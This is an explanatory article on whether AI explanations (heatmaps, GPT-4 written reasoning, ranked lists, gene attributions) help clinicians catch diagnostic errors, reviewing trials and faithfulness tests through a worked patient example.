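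Average accuracy is a poor test of whether explanations help clinicians spot errors. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist who sees only the output corrects 40 of these errors and wrongly changes 90 correct outputs, so 850 diagnoses are right. An explanation that exposes bad reasoning might raise her corrections to 60 and leave her wrong changes at 90, which makes 870 right. An explanation that only makes her more likely to agree with the software might cut her corrections to 20 and her wrong changes to 27, which makes 893 right. This second explanation gives the best total even though she catches half as many errors as she did with no explanation, because the software is usually right. Researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong outputs to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

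### Heatmaps that pointed to the wrong place

In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial.

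Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points alone and by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points alone and by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval includes both no benefit and recovery of more than half of the loss, but it excludes recovery of all of it.

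The heatmaps should have been easy to question. On one X-ray, the biased model highlighted the patient's bones, which lose density with age, and nothing in the lungs. Jabbour says in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that her team considered such explanations obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model.

One reason may be that a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. The clinician has to work out that coloured bones mean the model is estimating age, conclude that the prediction is weak evidence about the lungs, and then make the diagnosis without it. She can't simply reverse the prediction, because an 85-year-old may well have pneumonia. Radiologists might have done better than these participants, who were mostly generalists and took part in an online survey.

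Heatmaps did little to improve specialists' accuracy in an experiment described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both a prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the heatmap always came last, even that small increase could have come from another look at the scans. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

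In *The Effect of AI Explanations on Medical Experts Detecting Misdiagnosis*, Aslan (2024) tested several kinds of explanation online with 202 medical experts. The preliminary result was that experts detected the AI's misdiagnoses best with attribution-based explanations, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Heatmaps usually display these scores, so the finding appears to conflict with the JAMA trial. Before choosing a format on this basis, a hospital would also need to know how many correct diagnoses the experts rejected.

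### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

Language models can give their reasons in words, which should be easier to assess than a patch of colour. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis.

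A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists)
- a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification (30 radiologists)
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis (23 radiologists).

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

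| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% | 5.0 points higher, not significant |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 2.5 points higher, not significant |
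| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% | 12.2 points higher |

The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the group given only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group given a ranked list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

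The study's figures don't support that conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it came with almost none. With the reasoning, they accepted right advice more often but were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

GPT-4 also gave more accurate advice in the step-by-step format, because asking a model to reason in steps can change its answer. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. If radiologists were right 90% of the time after correct advice and 30% after wrong advice, that one extra case would add 3 points to their accuracy, about 40% of the 7.2-point difference.

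Spitzer and colleagues tested whether differences in the quality of GPT-4's advice explained the step-by-step format's advantage. In a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the odds of a right answer compared with the bare-diagnosis group. But when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, and the ranked list had the highest accuracy (95.8%, against 94.0% for step-by-step reasoning). The researchers object that this second check drops the cases where AI support made the most difference. That is fair, but those are also the cases where a format's effect is hardest to separate from the quality of its advice.

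The radiologists also seem not to have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. If they had checked each step, the errors should have made them more hesitant. Perhaps they recognised that the diagnosis was right and skimmed the reasoning.

The evidence against the ranked list is clearer. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of assessments, at least twice as often as with either of the other formats. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers choose from it and stop thinking of alternatives. The lists always had five diagnoses, however certain the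 model was, as in Everett and colleagues' trial.

The formats contained errors in partly different cases, which also weakens this comparison. Spitzer and colleagues add that ranked lists may become more suitable as models improve. But greater accuracy would give radiologists fewer wrong lists to follow without making them better at recognising the wrong ones.

A better experiment would show every group the same diagnoses, errors included, and vary only the explanation. It would also need more readings with wrong advice. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases in the step-by-step format, which gave 92 such readings. A trial would need about 290 in each group to have a reasonable chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of errors that clinicians caught, and more if many of the readings came from the same few cases.

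### Fluent explanations for lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in Nature Medicine, August 2026) compared explanations across levels of expertise. In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them.

Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a paragraph written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images. The table shows how much each format changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

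| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped clinicians most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, which is the pattern expected if they persuaded clinicians to accept the AI's output either way. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It would therefore raise average accuracy for any AI that was wrong less than about 42% of the time, and a developer who tested only average accuracy would choose it.

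Primary care physicians responded differently in a second experiment, in which 153 of them named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of a wide range of skin conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever its format. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects against bad explanations.

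However, the physicians' unaided accuracy was too low for wrong advice to reduce it much. Together they saw about 380 images with wrong advice. If they would have been right on 11.5% of those without help, the advice could have turned only about 44 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy also would not change when a physician replaced her own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer. The physicians also didn't follow much of the AI's correct advice, at least for their first diagnosis, so they may have resisted wrong advice partly because they resisted advice in general.

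The same experiment offers weak evidence that explanations can be worse than none. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 21 points, so chance could explain it.

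One benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). The correlation was also stronger than with the other explanation formats, even when the AI was wrong. A physician who is unsure can ask a colleague or order a test, even if she hasn't spotted the error.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. They called a participant "deferential" if the participant was correct only on images where the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resilience.

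This result is weak because each combination of format and order had about 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The "deferential" label also partly measures skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right on 11.5% of images would have about a 74% chance of getting every wrong-advice image wrong, and could then be labeled deferential. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, much as in the trials that tested who goes first without comparing explanations.

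### Liking an explanation and deciding better

Clinicians do want explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 participants agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Most were physicians, 15% were medical students and only 12% worked in radiology. They rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, as well as the option of no explanation, from 1 to 5.

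The favourite explanation was a bounding box (a rectangle drawn around the suspected disease) with a written report. It scored 4.18 for being understandable, 3.91 for completeness, 3.82 for speed and 3.88 for usefulness in practice. A heatmap alone scored 2.73 for being understandable, lower than the 3.24 for no explanation. Wagner and Schlippe suggest that the written report did well partly because doctors already know the format.

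Participants liked this format best, but 32% of their diagnoses with it were false and another 20% were partly false. Across all the formats, 50% of participants trusted the AI's false diagnoses. These figures aren't enough to rank the formats, because participants saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each, so a single difficult X-ray could determine a format's score. But they do show that a doctor can find an explanation clear, complete and practical and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

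Other experiments found the same gap between opinion and performance:

- Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points.
- Xu and colleagues' physicians became significantly more confident only with heatmaps and written explanations, but their accuracy rose most with the bare prediction.
- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and in their own diagnoses without making those diagnoses more accurate.

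A hospital that chooses software by asking its doctors which explanations they prefer could therefore buy the software with the most persuasive explanations. Preferences still affect whether doctors use the tool at all, as the abandoned stethoscopes showed, but hospitals need to measure them separately from how often doctors catch its errors.

### Which explanations can a clinician check?

Clinicians can check an explanation if it contains a claim about the patient that they can compare with the evidence. For example, if the software reports that Mrs Hale's nodule has spiky edges and draws a box around it, the radiologist can look at the scan to check. An explanation that the overall appearance and history are consistent with a new lung cancer only repeats the diagnosis.

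The dermatology system in the 2023 study gave explanations that clinicians could check, since it marked features dermatologists already use to recognise melanoma. The explanations did not improve accuracy in that study, but they did in a later one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The 76 dermatologists in the later study had an average balanced accuracy, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally, of 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The 2.8-point gain is modest, and it averages over the AI's right and wrong predictions, so it does not show whether the explanations helped dermatologists spot errors.

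Showing the relevant location alongside a written explanation may also make users less likely to be swayed by fluent text. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that written explanations led users to rely too much on the AI, and that adding heatmaps reduced this overreliance. Even a heatmap that does little by itself might help when paired with text, because the reader can check whether the two match.

Similar images often don't help clinicians check an AI's prediction, even though they appear to. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the system showed only images with the same label as its prediction. When it misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, it showed melanomas that resembled the mole, so the comparison gave clinicians little evidence against the prediction. Showing the most similar images of both melanomas and harmless moles would let clinicians weigh one diagnosis against the other.

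Even a true and checkable claim can mislead if it also fits the alternative diagnosis. Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but irregular mole whose written explanation included the claim that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and a reader who looked would have found some. For Mrs Hale, suppose (with invented figures) that 60% of new lung cancers and 50% of bowel cancers that have spread to the lung have spiky edges. If the two diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, a radiologist who confirmed the spiky edges would raise the probability of a new lung cancer only from 50% to about 55%.

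A more useful explanation would concentrate on findings that separate the likely diagnoses and include evidence against the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues suggest showing conflicting features when the clinician disagrees with the AI, but they did not test this. The text in their experiments tended to present supporting features instead, because a language model wrote it to justify a prediction that another model had already made. Such text can describe the mole correctly without explaining why the diagnostic model called it melanoma.

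Whether readers can check a claim also depends on their expertise. In the Columbia article, Xu says that an expert can evaluate an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. With a multimodal model, the same clinician can be an expert on one part of an explanation and inexperienced on another. Mrs Hale's radiologist can check a sentence about the edges of the nodule, but she may find the next sentence, about the KRAS variant, as convincing as the lay people found the paragraphs about moles.

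## How are predictions from images, text and genomic data explained separately?

Developers use different methods to explain predictions from images, text and genomic data, so Mrs Hale's radiologist has different things to check for each. Suppose the hospital has three models that each estimate the probability that her nodule is a new lung cancer rather than bowel cancer that has spread. One uses only the CT scan, another only the referral note, and the third only the tumour's genomic data.

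Sun, Akman and Schuller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Medical Applications*, write an explanation as z = Explain(f, x), where f is the model, x is the patient's data and z is what the clinician sees. An explanation that depended only on x could look sensible and still reveal nothing about the model. A radiologist can judge whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it fits what she knows about the disease, but to judge its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model used, she usually has to alter the model or the data and see what changes.

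### Explaining a scan

Many image models are convolutional networks. They turn a scan into feature maps, which are small grids that record how strongly a particular pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used way to turn these grids into a heatmap:

1. Choose the output to explain. Here it is y, the model's score for "new lung cancer" before the model converts it to a probability.
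2. For each feature map Aᵏ, calculate the gradient, which is how much y would change if the value in one cell rose slightly. Average the gradients over all Z cells to get one weight for the map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and replace negative values with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Stretch the grid L to the size of the scan and colour it.

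Suppose one feature map responds to spiky edges and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to smooth outlines and has a weight of −0.3. In the cell that contains Mrs Hale's nodule, the two maps have values of 4 and 1, so the heatmap value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. If she had a second, smooth nodule in the other lung, the values there might be 0 and 3, which give −0.9. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap would leave the second nodule uncoloured, even though the radiologist would want to know that it counted against a new lung cancer.

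The grid is also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues describe grids of 14 × 14 cells for two standard networks. If a CT slice is 350 mm wide, each cell covers 25 mm, nearly twice the diameter of the nodule. Stretching the grid to fit the slice smooths the colours but adds no detail. The radiologist can check whether the coloured area includes the nodule, but not whether the model responded to its edges, its density or a blood vessel beside it.

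Occlusion is a more direct method that covers one part of the scan at a time, often with a grey square, and runs the model again. If the probability of a new lung cancer falls from 80% to 35% when the square covers the nodule, the model's output depended on that area. A 16 × 16 grid requires 256 extra runs, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Occlusion can mislead because part of the fall may be a response to the square itself, which wouldn't appear in a real scan. Researchers can check this by blurring the area instead, and by covering areas of the same size elsewhere in the lung.

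A concept-based explanation uses named clinical features. In one design, the model scores each feature from 0 to 1 and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. For example, the model might give Mrs Hale 0.9 for "spiky edges", which has a weight of 2, and 0.1 for "more than one nodule", which has a weight of −1.5. With a constant of −0.3, the total is −0.3 + 1.8 − 0.15 = 1.35, which converts to a probability of 79%. Unlike a heatmap, this design lets the radiologist correct the model. If she thinks the edges are smooth, she can change 0.9 to 0, and the probability falls to 39%.

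However, a concept score may reflect more than the concept it is named after. During training, the "spiky edges" score may also come to carry other information that helps with the diagnosis, such as which scanner took the image. Developers can look for this by comparing the scores with radiologists' ratings of the same nodules. The list of concepts may also omit the feature that matters most for a particular patient.

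### Tests that heatmaps have failed

If a heatmap explains a model, it should change when someone scrambles the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

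In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so the networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Similarly, if a model were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, its heatmaps might still outline the nodules. A radiologist who saw only the heatmaps could easily think the model had learned to recognise cancer.

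*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive, and neither is passing, because a heatmap can depend on the model and still be a poor guide to which parts of the image the model used.

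*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared heatmaps with outlines of the disease on X-rays of pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. As a baseline, the researchers averaged the outlines from all the training and validation images and used this one map for every patient. Grad-CAM did not locate the abnormality significantly better than the average map, and four other heatmap methods did significantly worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average map scored 0.14 and a network trained to outline the abnormality scored 0.40, so the disease was visible enough for software to find it much more accurately than the heatmaps did.

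A later benchmark on X-rays from Stanford also found that heatmaps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used that benchmark to test two newer models. For 520 findings, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer. When radiologists marked one point per finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Results varied greatly by disease. The convolutional network's maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts at one hospital but only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining at another, perhaps partly because a heart is a much larger target.

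When a heatmap misses the disease, the model may have used something else, or the heatmap may not accurately show what the model used. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes models that were right on more than 94% of pituitary tumours, although the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Either possibility could account for that result. Developers can train a model so that its heatmaps match experts' outlines more closely, but a closer match wouldn't show that the heatmaps had become more accurate about what the model used.

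Chapagai and colleagues tested whether clinicians can treat a strange heatmap as a sign of a wrong diagnosis. They examined 303,768 decisions per model, using X-rays from Stanford, two hospitals in Hanoi and the American hospital whose images had trained the models. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest:

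E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, E is 1.6. A low value would suggest that the model used something outside the body, such as a text label. But for the convolutional network, the median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags.

The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag would have a higher E than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure would score 50%. At the original hospital, E scored 48% for the convolutional network, while the model's own confidence scored 65%. In Hanoi, E scored 62% and confidence 69%. A rule combining E with confidence, set up at the original hospital, worked slightly worse in Hanoi than confidence alone. Flags with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong slightly more often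 at the original hospital but right more often in Hanoi.

E is a crude measure, because a heatmap can lie entirely within the chest and still highlight the wrong lung. Chapagai and colleagues also did not ask radiologists to read the heatmaps, so a radiologist might still be able to spot some errors from them. Their results do show that a heatmap in a sensible place is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, even though both models had passed the random-weight test.

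The researchers also point out that a heatmap may not provide evidence beyond the model's score. Some networks, including their convolutional one, average each feature map and then take a weighted sum of the averages. For these networks, the values in the Grad-CAM map, before negative ones are removed, add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The heatmap shows where the evidence for the score lies, but a confident false alarm also has strong evidence behind it, and that evidence can lie in the lung, as it would for a real cancer.

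Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the faithfulness of heatmaps. One method keeps only the most highlighted parts of an image and checks how well the model's prediction is preserved. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this measure for chest X-rays, while a random selection of pixels scored 0.683. The study recommends caution with the measure because the ranking conflicted with another test and with how the heatmaps looked. A hospital should therefore not choose a heatmap method based on one score.

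### Highlighted words and written reasons

The text model's input is Mrs Hale's referral note, which mentions her earlier bowel cancer. Word-level attribution scores words or phrases by how much they affected the output. A simple method is to delete a phrase and run the model again. If the model's probability of a new lung cancer rises from 40% to 75% without the phrase about bowel cancer, the phrase had lowered it by 35 percentage points. The radiologist can check that the phrase is in the note, that it is true and that it concerns Mrs Hale rather than a relative.

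Single-word scores are hard to interpret because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. If the note said "no sign of recurrence", the display might highlight "recurrence" without showing whether the model had used "no". Deleting only "no" would test this, because the output should then move towards cancer that has spread if the model had used the word. Scoring whole phrases also helps, but someone has to decide where each phrase begins and ends.

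Some systems instead display attention weights, which control how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next step of a model's calculation. They are convenient because the model has already computed them. But Hasnain, Hameed and colleagues (2026) caution in *Explainable AI for multi-omics in precision medicine*, a review of 116 studies, that attention weights may not represent what each input contributed.

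A language model can also write a rationale, such as "The earlier bowel cancer makes spread to the lung more likely." This is easier to read than a set of coloured words, and the radiologist can check the medical claim, but she can't tell from the sentence whether the bowel cancer affected the answer. If the model gives its answer first, it then writes text that fits the answer, and that text doesn't have to describe the calculation that produced the answer. If the model reasons before answering, the reasoning can influence the answer but doesn't have to determine it. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis through reasoning that contained errors.

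Suppose the text model has learned that letters from the bowel cancer clinic usually concern cancers that have spread, and that it relies mainly on the letterhead. The rationale about Mrs Hale's medical history would still be true and medically sensible. A developer could expose this problem by taking 100 letters and deleting the passage each rationale cites, then restoring it and deleting an unrelated passage of the same length. If deleting the cited passage changed the answer for 60 letters and deleting the unrelated one changed it for 5, the rationales would usually identify something the model used. If the figures were 20 and 18, the rationales would be little better than passages chosen at random.

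Recent tests suggest that vision-language models, which read images and text together and answer in words, may not always base their answers on the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied several models that answer questions about chest X-rays. One of them, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received the question without the X-ray. This could happen even if the model used the image, because the image might have supported the same answers. But covering the area of the X-ray that radiologists had marked also had almost no effect. If such a model wrote that the heart looked enlarged on the X-ray, the statement could be true even if the X-ray had not influenced the answer.

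Three versions of another model, MedGemma, did use the image, but their attention poorly predicted which parts affected the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the image's 256 patches in turn and compared the effect on the answer with the attention the patch had received. The rank correlation for the original version was −0.10, so patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. On another set of X-rays it was +0.06, also close to zero.

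These experiments tested heatmaps, not written rationales, and the researchers don't claim that every explanation from such models fails. On one set of X-rays, covering the marked area affected the answers of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, much more than covering a random area of the same size. On another set, the difference wasn't clear. A developer would therefore need to repeat the test on a hospital's own images before telling radiologists that the model relies on the parts of the image they would expect.

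Training a model to answer consistently may not make it rely on the image. After extra training, one version of MedGemma was less likely to change its answer when a question was reworded, but it gave the same answer without the image up to 77.9% of the time. A hospital that tested only whether answers and rationales were consistent could mistake this consistency for better reasoning.

### Explaining a DNA variant or a gene's activity

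"Genomic data" can mean DNA variants or gene expression. A laboratory reports a DNA variant, such as the one in Mrs Hale's KRAS gene, as present or absent. Gene expression measures how active a gene is, usually by the amount of RNA that cells have copied from it. Hasnain and colleagues note that expression changes over time and differs between types of cell, whereas DNA is largely the same throughout the body (a tumour also acquires variants of its own). A molecular pathologist can look up a reported variant in a database. An expression level is harder to check because it also depends on how many tumour cells the sample contained and how the laboratory processed it.

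Suppose the laboratory also measures expression in Mrs Hale's tumour and finds that NKX2-1, a gene that is active in many lung cancers, has an activity of 8 units. Integrated gradients is one way to calculate how much the gene contributed to the model's score S. It compares the patient's data x with a baseline x̄, a reference input that represents the absence of the signal:

attribution of gene i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

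The method moves from the baseline to the patient's values in small steps. At each step, it calculates a gradient for each gene, which is how much the score would change if that gene became slightly more active. It then averages each gene's gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the patient's value and the baseline to get the gene's attribution. The attributions of all the genes add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's.

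Suppose the score rises by 10 for each unit of NKX2-1 activity up to 4 units and then stays flat. At Mrs Hale's level of 8, the gradient is zero, so a method that used only the gradient at her own values would assign the gene no importance. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here zero activity, to her level. The gradient is 10 along the first half of the path and zero along the rest, so the average is 5. Multiplying this by the change in activity gives an attribution of 5 × 8 = 40.

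The choice of baseline can reverse that conclusion. If the developer uses a typical lung cancer with an activity of 6, the whole path lies on the flat part and the attribution is zero. Both figures are correct, because one compares Mrs Hale with no activity and the other compares her with a typical lung cancer. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) lists dependence on the baseline as a weakness of the method. A pathologist cannot interpret the attribution if the display omits the baseline.

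For a model that takes a DNA sequence as input, developers can simulate mutations by changing one letter, running the model again and recording how the prediction changes. Each position has three alternative letters, so testing every single-letter change in a sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 runs. If restoring the usual letter in Mrs Hale's KRAS gene lowers the predicted probability of a new lung cancer from 55% to 52%, the variant added 3 percentage points. This resembles occlusion, but the replacement is a real DNA letter rather than a grey square. The method measures only the effect on the model's prediction, which may differ from the effect in a living cell. Testing one letter at a time also misses effects that appear only when two letters change together.

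### Grouping genes, and why single genes are unstable

Expression data can contain thousands of genes, too many for a pathologist to review one by one, so developers often group them into pathways, which are sets of genes that work together on a task such as passing on growth signals. Developers can add up the genes' attributions within each pathway after the model has run, or build the pathways into the model. A pathologist can then check whether an active growth pathway makes sense for the tumour.

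Grouping genes by pathway can hide large attributions that cancel out. If three genes in a pathway have attributions of +6, +5 and −9, their total of +2 makes the pathway look unimportant. Some genes belong to several pathways, so adding up the pathway totals would count them more than once. Hasnain and colleagues also warn that when a model uses a network of known biological relationships, the choice of network affects both its predictions and its explanations.

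But there is a good reason to group genes whose activity rises and falls together. NAPSA, for example, is often active in the same lung cancers as NKX2-1. Suppose both have an activity of 8 in Mrs Hale's tumour, and that a developer trains three simple models with these formulas:

| Model's score | Attribution to NKX2-1 | Attribution to NAPSA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × NKX2-1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
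| 5 × NAPSA | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2.5 × NKX2-1 + 2.5 × NAPSA | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the two genes always have the same activity, these models give identical predictions for every patient, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another. Small differences in the training data could determine which formula the developer gets. The explanation for Mrs Hale could therefore change from one gene to the other after a software update, even though her score stayed at 40 and the total for the two genes stayed the same.

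The problem is worse when a study measures many more genes than it has patients, because the model then has more ways to fit the same data. Hasnain and colleagues name unstable attributions as one consequence. A developer can measure this instability by training the model 20 times on different random samples of patients. If NKX2-1 has one of the ten highest attributions in 19 of the 20 models, the pathologist can take it more seriously than a gene that ranks that high in only six.

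Parts of a text can be correlated, just as genes can. If Mrs Hale's note mentioned the bowel cancer twice, deleting either mention alone might not change the prediction, so both would appear unimportant.

### Why a high attribution does not show what caused the disease

An attribution describes how the model used a measurement, and a model can use anything that helps it predict. NKX2-1 has a high attribution in this example because its activity suggests that the tumour began in the lung, but that activity didn't necessarily cause the cancer. The KRAS variant may well have helped the tumour grow, but it may receive an attribution close to zero because KRAS variants occur in both cancers.

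Inherited variants cause a similar problem. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome are often inherited together, so a model may rely on a harmless variant because it usually accompanies a harmful one. A gene could also receive a high attribution simply because two laboratories measure it differently, if one processed most of the lung cancers in the training data and the other most of the bowel cancers.

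Researchers need evidence beyond a model's attributions to find out whether a variant causes disease, such as an experiment that introduces the variant into healthy cells and tests whether they grow abnormally. A high attribution can help them choose which variants to test, but a pathologist should not report a variant as harmful just because a model relied on it.

### Regions, phrases and genes have no common scale

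The table gives the results for Mrs Hale from the examples above.

| Data | Method | What it points to | What the number measures | Mrs Hale's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan | Grad-CAM | A region | Strength relative to the brightest part of the same heatmap | 1.0 at the nodule |
| CT scan | Occlusion | A covered square | Change in probability when grey replaces the area | 45 points lower |
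| CT scan | Concepts | A named feature | Feature score multiplied by its weight | +1.8 for spiky edges |
| Referral note | Word-level attribution | A phrase | Change in probability when the phrase is absent | 35 points higher |
| Referral note | Written rationale | A stated reason | No number | Earlier bowel cancer |
| DNA sequence | Simulated mutation | A DNA letter | Change in probability when the usual letter returns | 3 points lower |
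| Gene expression | Integrated gradients | A gene, or a pathway after adding | Contribution to the score relative to a baseline | 40 or 0 for NKX2-1, depending on the baseline |

The 40 for NKX2-1 and the 1.0 for the nodule are on different scales, so comparing them is not useful. Software usually rescales a Grad-CAM map to make its highest point 1, so the brightest spot looks equally bright whether the model gives a probability of 51% or 99%. The gene's 40 is in the units of a different model's score.

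Converting everything to percentage points would not solve the problem, because the same increase in a score can raise the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. In log-odds, the scale on which the concept model adds up evidence, an increase of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

The methods also use different comparisons. Occlusion covers the nodule with a grey square, word-level attribution removes a phrase, and integrated gradients compares a gene with a baseline chosen by the developer. A larger square or a longer phrase would usually produce a larger change, so even the 45 points for the nodule and the 35 points for the bowel cancer don't show that the scan matters more than the note.

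## How can one explanation cover images, text and genomic data together?

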